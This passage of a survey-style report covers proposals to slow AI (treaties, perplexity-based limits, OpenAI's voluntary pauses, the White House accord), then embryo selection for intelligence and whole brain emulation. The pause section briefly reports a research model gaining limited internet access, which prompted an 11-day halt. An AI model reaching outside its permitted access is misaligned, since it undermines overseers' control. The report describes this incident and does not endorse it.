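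A country that openly broke the treaty would face sanctions, and other members could then disrupt its project by other means. The restrictions would end once researchers had spent years reliably solving problems in alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that the treaty would work if governments adopted it promptly, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate. They wanted a halt before AI could automate AI research. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its systems have already begun to automate more of that work.

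### The case against a halt

The most obvious objection to a treaty slowing AI is that somebody would cheat. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and a secret AI programme might need far fewer. Large training runs should be easier to detect than biological research because chips and power supplies are hard to hide, but work on algorithms could be as hard to detect as biological research, since it requires little more than computers and time. An AI treaty would need better compliance than the Montreal Protocol did, because a single successful violation might be enough to produce superintelligence.

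A country could also break the treaty openly. Since it would still have its chips, it might train a dangerous system before other countries could react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and closing the factories could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

Critics also fear the power such a treaty would give governments, which would control most large computers and monitor thousands of scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if its makers could control superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. The strength of this reply depends largely on how soon superintelligence could arrive. If it is decades away whatever governments do, the surveillance would begin immediately to prevent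 a distant danger. Safeguards such as shared international control and a narrow legal mandate would help whether superintelligence is near or distant.

A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, point to faster scientific discovery, new treatments for disease and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Existing models would remain available under the treaty, but during a halt lasting decades, some patients would die whom better models might have saved. The founders of Mechanize argue that a halt would sacrifice enormous wealth and would fail anyway. If the risk of human extinction is 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts believe, a halt that removes most of that risk is worth the lost benefits. A halt is much harder to justify if the risk is tiny or the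 work would only move somewhere else.

The United States would give up its lead in AI if it paused development alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China is much further behind in hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

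If training runs in the two countries differed by the same ratio, about 14 to 1, threefold yearly gains in efficiency would let China make up the difference in about two and a half years, even if it got no more chips. Two sites are a rough guide to two countries, but the comparison suggests that a lead in hardware does not guarantee an equally long lead in capability. It also suggests that a compute cap would be hard to negotiate, because the United States would have to give up its clearest advantage, as the Soviet Union asked it to do with atomic bombs in 1946.

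### Limits that depend on safeguards

Amodei wants to slow AI without stopping it. In an essay in September, he set out several possible international agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban plainly dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

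Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make the process much safer. The argument is persuasive if the alternative is extremely fast progress, because a short delay could then give people time to understand several generations of AI. But a country that hoped to win through speed alone would still have a reason to refuse, and other countries would need a way to detect that it hadn't slowed down.

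OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability p_i to the i-th token (a word or part of a word) in a test of N tokens, its perplexity is

e^L, where L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. L is called the loss. Developers normally measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and before further training turns the model into an assistant.

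Perplexity has a large advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a better algorithm produces an equally good model with a third of the compute, the model can fall under a compute cap, but its perplexity will still reflect how good it is. If algorithms improved that much every year, a compute cap would become 243 times looser in five years, and a perplexity limit would not loosen in this way.

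On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

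Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposed adaptive speed limit as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since the limit also rises when evidence shows that a technology is safe. But the criticism is fair about the details, because without a starting point or an independent judge, each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were adequate.

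Perplexity also misses many improvements in AI models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently.

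Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining losses and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Companies could then keep improving a model's ability to write code or do science while its pretraining loss stayed the same. A useful limit would therefore need to combine loss with tests of the finished model, even though such tests can miss dangers.

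Outside evaluators could help check whether companies were complying. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access similar to its employees', including offices and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of this scrutiny. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. Companies thus face much the same trade-off as states, because evidence that would reassure rivals may also help those rivals compete.

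### What has slowed so far

Most of the year's laws, promises and proposals have not slowed AI development at all. OpenAI's two pauses are the exceptions:

| Event in 2026 | Legally binding? | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Slowed some reinforcement learning for a planned two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Stopped training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days |
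| White House accord | No | No known slowdown |
| Agreed limits on capability | No, only a proposal | None |
| Antitrust lawsuit | Not unless a court rules | None, but it may discourage companies from agreeing to slow down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not unless Congress passes it | None |

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

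The pauses show that a leading company can stop voluntarily, despite what OpenAI called "a real competitive cost". They are much weaker evidence about whether the whole field can slow down. OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 11 days of progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by only about 3%.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire outside auditors and give independent board members responsibility for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements and put no limit on capability or speed. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the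 companies have agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. People who oppose slowing AI can reasonably prefer this approach, because auditors may find dangerous faults without the United States losing its lead. But confirming that a company has followed its own rules does not show that the rules are strict enough.

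Companies that jointly set stricter rules may violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other.

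The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose the strictest limit of this kind. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, it would lose one of the main advantages of banning only systems that nobody has built.

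In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Amodei wants an international speed limit on the process, and Kaplan writes that it must not happen without human oversight. Supporters of these limits would have to define recursive self-improvement in a way that inspectors could check, because AI already does part of the work of building new models and no obvious line separates assistance from self-improvement.

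## Could enhanced human cognition be an alternative route?

A society that held AI back would still want the cures and inventions people hope to get from it. Some writers think cognitive enhancement could produce people capable of supplying them. Advocates prefer enhancement to AI partly because enhanced people would still have human brains and grow up in human families, so their motives would be easier to understand than a machine's.

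The most ambitious target comes from *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024). Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research on human genetic engineering, doubts that today's researchers can solve the problems that advanced AI poses, and wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points, so this would mean an IQ of 205. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion would reach that score by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

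### Methods for adults and for embryos

No existing method enhances human cognition enough to be an alternative route. Stimulants such as modafinil help tired people stay alert but do little for healthy, rested adults, and Benson-Tilsen considers existing "smart drugs" far too weak. Benson-Tilsen also lists a more speculative approach, treating adult brains with signalling molecules, but does not know whether it would work. Such molecules might, for example, restore a childlike capacity to learn.

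A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to pass signals between a brain and a machine. Implants already let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but these are abilities most people already have. To enhance cognition, a computer would have to send back something that helps the brain think, and Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody knows how to write such software. Connecting distant parts of one brain might work better. However, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen estimates that a large effect would take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding more would do serious damage.

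Adult gene editing would change the DNA in a person's existing brain cells. The editing molecules are hard to deliver and can damage DNA, and many cells would not receive them. Some of the relevant genes also have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), but nobody has yet shown any gain in a person.

Germline editing avoids some of these problems by changing an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that every cell of the child inherits the change. But each genetic variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, so a large gain would require many edits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, adds that researchers usually know which variants accompany a trait but not which ones cause it, and that gene-editing tools cannot yet safely make more than a few different changes.

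Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without changing their DNA. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfers one embryo at a time to the womb. Before the transfer, it can take a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. Companies already sell this service, and its effect is much easier to calculate than that of the other methods.

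### The arithmetic of embryo selection

The expected gain in IQ, compared with choosing one of the couple's embryos at random, is

gain = i(n) × σ × r

Here i(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, σ is the spread among siblings, and r is the predictor's accuracy, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out the gain for a perfect predictor. They set σ at 7.5 points, which follows if genes account for half of the variance in IQ (the square of the standard deviation) and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings:

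15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5

The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

Geneticists usually measure a real score's accuracy by its correlation with test results, which reflect upbringing and luck as well as genes. With that measure, σ must be the spread in siblings' actual IQs, about 15/√2 = 10.6 points. Even a perfect genetic predictor then has an r of only 7.5/10.6, or 0.71, and the gain is still 11.5 points.

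### What real scores can do

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used real DNA to test how much smaller the gain would be in practice. It paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random as imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each couple. The best available score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ (r ≈ 0.21). Choosing the top-scoring embryo raised predicted IQ by about 3 points, or about 2.5 with five embryos, the number a typical IVF cycle yields.

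That calculation assumed that a score distinguishes siblings as well as it distinguishes strangers, which is probably untrue for intelligence. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) compared non-identical twins in England and Wales to see whether the twin with the higher score also did better on tests. Among young adults, the correlation was 0.15 within twin pairs and 0.30 among unrelated people. Scores for intelligence partly reflect family advantages, such as educated or wealthy parents, that all of a couple's embryos would share. Scores for height distinguish siblings much better, with a correlation of 0.53 within pairs and 0.61 among unrelated people.

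Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, claims a within-family correlation of about 0.45 for its score after correcting for the unreliability of short IQ tests. The uncorrected correlation was 0.36 in British siblings. The correction is reasonable in principle, because an embryo's genes affect the child's ability rather than luck on the day of a test. But it explains little of the disagreement, since a similar correction would raise the twin figure only from 0.15 to about 0.19. Herasight may have a better score, but it keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result, and the employees who reported it own shares in the company.

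*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates the most that any score based on common genetic variants could achieve. A large study of siblings found that these variants explain about 14% of the variance in IQ within families. This limits the correlation between score and IQ among siblings to about 0.37, and the gain from selecting among ten embryos to 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on the same test taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Rare variants and better tests could raise the limit.

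The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

| Embryos | i(n) | r = 0.15 (twin study) | r = 0.37 (estimated limit) | r = 0.45 (company claim) | r = 0.71 (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

### Why the gains flatten

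Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. An extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the others, and the chance of that is 1 in 11 for the eleventh embryo but 1 in 1,001 for the thousand-and-first. When a later embryo does score highest, its margin tends to be smaller. Karavani and colleagues show that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. Improving the predictor matters more, because doubling its accuracy (r) doubles the gain.

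Most couples will get less than the table suggests. The chosen embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, in which case the parents must use their second or third choice. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used records from IVF patients to estimate that these losses, together with small numbers of eggs, would reduce the gain from the best score available in 2016 to less than one IQ point. *PEStimate*, a 2026 tool for predicting the results of screening against disease, also found that earlier estimates were too high because they ignored failed implantations. Parents who select for several traits at once gain less on each.

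The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Suppose two parents of average IQ use a genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ to choose the best of ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues calculate that the child's IQ would have a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below 100.

The number of exceptionally able people matters more for society. About 1.35 people in a thousand have an IQ above 145. Roughly 3% of American babies are born through IVF. If parents chose among five embryos for that share of all births, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 7% at the accuracy Herasight claims, and by about 1.5% at the accuracy in the twin study. Better schools might raise it as much. These estimates fit Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not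 drastic effects over fifty years.

### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought the effects could be much larger if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell. A laboratory could then choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make more embryos, and choose again, a process called iterated embryo selection. Sparrow (2013) calls it "in vitro eugenics" because it would produce several human generations without anyone being born.

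At six months each, ten rounds would take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary generations. If each round added as much as the first, choosing the best of ten embryos in each of the ten rounds would add 24 points at the accuracy in the twin study and 73 at the accuracy Herasight claims. Later rounds would probably add less because selection uses up the variation among the embryos.

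Nobody can yet make working human eggs or sperm this way, though scientists have done so in mice. The cells need the right chemical marks on their DNA to control which genes are active, and Benson-Tilsen considers this the main obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. The process would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which most parents might find unappealing.

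Predictions of very large gains go further than the evidence supports. Benson-Tilsen calculates that, assuming an accuracy of one-third, raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations would add about 50 IQ points. At the accuracy in the twin study, the same change would add only about 22. Some predictions are far higher because animal breeders have achieved enormous changes in traits such as milk yield. In a discussion titled *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, Shulman replied that breeders got those results partly by sacrificing the animals' ability to survive in the wild, and that variants that each help a little may not help as much in combination.

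*How to Make Superbabies* argues for editing embryos instead of selecting among them. It estimates that the best of 500 embryos would be about 12 IQ points above the parents and that 500 edits would achieve far more. This is right in principle, because an editor could choose each variant instead of relying on a lucky combination. But the estimate for editing assumes that researchers can find the variants that cause higher intelligence and make hundreds of changes without harming the embryo.

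### Waiting for the children to grow up

Even a perfect method would take a generation to have any effect. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. If scientists could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells by 2036 and then spent five years on ten rounds of selection, the first children would turn 25 in the late 2060s. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, but gives several reasons to pursue it anyway.

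Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a slow method might still be ready in time. Suppose it has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is then

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5%

If enhanced people could make the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, speeding up the research would prevent a disaster in up to 5% of cases. If AGI instead has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the figure is about 1%. These estimates are generous because they assume that AGI would be disastrous without enhanced people and harmless with them. Under the same assumptions, the chance that AGI would not have arrived within 40 years is only 13%, or 1.5% at the higher yearly rate. Enhancement therefore looks like a reasonable backup, but a poor substitute for safety work now.

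A moratorium on AI would make enhancement more useful if it could last long enough for an enhanced generation to grow up. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause needs a purpose, and that raising a generation better able to solve alignment would provide one. A credible plan for enhanced people to deliver the benefits expected from AI might also weaken the case for racing ahead, though Benson-Tilsen expects this effect to be small. AI companies and their investors want profits within a few years, which a more gifted generation in the 2050s would not provide.

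Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be faster overall. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who are already alive. Researchers enhancing adult brains would have to try each method on volunteers and wait months or years for the results. They would also have fewer customers. Parents already pay for technology to protect their children from disease, and much the same technology could select for intelligence.

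### Safety, fairness and wisdom

Choosing among a couple's own embryos is relatively safe, because any of them could have been born anyway. But choosing by score may also favour harmful traits. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by one of the scientists behind the 2019 study, notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Herasight found no such link with autistic traits in American children. Editing also risks accidental changes to DNA, which the child's descendants could inherit.

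The service is also expensive, with prices of up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the DNA in genetic studies comes from Europeans. Herasight says the effect of its score is about two-thirds as strong in African American children as in European American ones. If enhancement became powerful while it was still expensive, wealthy families could buy a lasting advantage. Public funding would spread the benefits more widely, but it would give governments a reason to influence which children people have.

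In the early twentieth century, the eugenics movement led governments in many countries to sterilise people by force, and it helped to justify mass murder in Nazi Germany. Companies today sell parents a choice, which is very different, but if most children in a school were enhanced, parents who disliked the idea might still feel they had to join in. The children cannot consent. James Tabery, a bioethicist, told NPR that a child who fell short might be told, "We paid for you to be smart."

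Raising test scores may not bring the qualities that matter most, such as wisdom and good judgement. Benson-Tilsen accepts that these are probably harder to increase than intelligence, and treats IQ as a very imperfect measure. The plan is to enhance so many people that some will have these qualities by chance. That could work for solving a technical problem, which may need only a few exceptional people, but it wouldn't stop the others from using their abilities badly. Some might join AI companies and speed up the work that Benson-Tilsen hopes to slow. In terms of differential technological development, intelligence is a general-purpose resource that would advance dangerous research as well as protective research.

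### Cloning, editing and the law

Societies have restrained this route too. Cloning could copy an exceptionally gifted adult without anyone knowing which genes affect intelligence, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that it could produce children three or four standard deviations above average. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned human child, and many countries forbid cloning people.

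The founders of Mechanize stress that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. This delay helps to explain why no government has broken the taboo to get ahead of its rivals. Other genetic methods that act before birth would be just as slow, which makes them easier to restrain but also less useful as an alternative to AI. Cloning also has a high risk of failure, and few parents want it, so its absence is partly due to weak demand as well as law.

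Heritable editing has been harder to prevent. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support (Foong 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Although he evaded the norm against heritable editing, other scientists condemned him instead of racing to catch up.

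In March 2019 leading scientists called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing* explains that they wanted each country to promise not to approve it until certain conditions were met, rather than ban it permanently. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy went further and asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium, as Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) reports. Many of their members develop gene therapies for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work.

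Heritable editing is already illegal in much of the world, including the United States and most of Europe, according to *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025). The American ban is mainly a clause in a spending law that stops the drug regulator from considering applications, and it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

Companies are now testing these limits. In November 2025 the same three organisations repeated their call after reports of commercial plans to make heritable editing normal. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh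 the risks.

Embryo selection faces fewer barriers. American law allows parents to select for IQ, although professional societies warn that the genetic scores are not reliable enough. Companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos and helped to create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explains that British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease. Surveys have found that only 13% to 28% of people approve of screening embryos for intelligence, but public opinion might shift. *Iterated embryo selection* notes that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

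Editing embryos to prevent disease could make enhancement easier even if no company sets out to raise intelligence. Once clinics could safely make many edits in an embryo, they could use the same equipment for both. A country that allowed editing only against disease would have to check which variants each clinic had changed, and decide whether to allow edits to variants that affect both health and intelligence.

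## Could whole brain emulation be an alternative route?

Genetic enhancement is slow because children take decades to grow up. Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait by running a detailed model of an adult brain on a computer. If this succeeded, the emulation would think like a person, and anyone with enough computers could copy it.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the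 writer's brain would either recall the event or find that the memory was gone.

Building an emulation involves three tasks. Researchers must record activity in living brains to learn how neurons respond to their inputs. They must also map the brain's structure, which they can do in enough detail only after death. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of all the brain's neurons and the synapses connecting them. Finally, researchers must turn the map into equations, adjust them until their output matches the recordings, and run them in a real or virtual body.

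### From the 2008 roadmap to the 2025 report

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out these steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), when the only animal with a complete connectome was a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*. They did not know how much biological detail an emulation would need, so their estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. A single modern AI chip can reach the lower figure, but nobody knows how to build a computer that could reach the upper one. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirement radically uncertain.

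The tools have improved much more than the theory. This is roughly where the five most studied species stood in 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons, for minutes | Crawling and simple responses |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye control and reflex swimming |
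| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre (0.2%) | Up to a million neurons (about 1%) | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre (0.00007%) | Tiny areas, in patients | Test runs with guessed wiring |

Even the small human sample is mostly unfinished. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

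In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion very simple neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The model ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. The researchers guessed the wiring from a coarse scan of one of their own brains and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The run showed that a computer can handle that many simulated neurons, but not that they would behave like a person's.

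### The cost of a connectome

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on flies and fish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the price down to about one cent per neuron.

Mouse neurons are larger than fly neurons and have more branches. Schons puts the cost of having people correct the software's mistakes at about $1,000 per mouse neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $7–21 billion for the same work. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts this human labour about 80-fold. If it works that well across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate would fall to between $90 million and $260 million.

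Imaging is harder to speed up with software. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to photograph a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so the same microscopes would need about 9,600 years. One alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a gel that expands it up to twentyfold, so that cheaper light microscopes can pick out the synapses. It also lets them stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

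With these methods, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and the first human one about $100 billion at current equipment prices. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes another project, which would give more biologists access to fast imaging.

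### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Scientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how each neuron responds electrically. According to The Transmitter, the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann raised similar doubts in 2013.

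In a 2023 experiment on worms, researchers used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Recording every neuron would fill many of these gaps, but nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time. The worm is difficult because it twists faster than software can follow. In mice, the best recordings measure a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons thinks a good emulation needs 200 measurements a second from every neuron. A whole mouse brain would therefore require 700 times as many measurements a second as the best mouse recordings make, and a human brain 860,000 times as many. Light does not reach deep into a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue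 they pass through, so complete recordings of a mammal's brain are unlikely for a long time.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way round this. Researchers would study small animals to learn how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then use that to predict how the neurons in a large, dead brain would have behaved. There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But predicting one property of one kind of synapse is much easier than predicting the activity of a whole brain.

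### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. The company started with a published model of the fly's brain in which each of about 140,000 neurons adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

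w_ij = k × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses between them, s_j is 1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and k is a single constant for the whole brain. This is very crude, but when researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the response resembled a real fly's. They had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere.

Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's program sent signals from the virtual body to this brain, read a few output neurons, and turned them into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". Separate software, already trained on the movements of real flies, moved the legs. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to do this, none of which were in Eon's model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script could have replaced the brain if it made the body groom when dusty, eat when there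 was sugar, and otherwise walk. In its own account, which is more modest than the announcement, Eon accepts that learning and hormones are largely missing.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that lifelike movement can be misleading evidence of a successful emulation. They connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning happened in this network, so a randomly wired brain would probably have worked just as well.

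A better test would compare the model's internal activity with that of a living animal, including after researchers silence particular neurons. In one existing test, models use ten seconds of recorded activity from a zebrafish to predict the next thirty. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed definitions and standards of proof.

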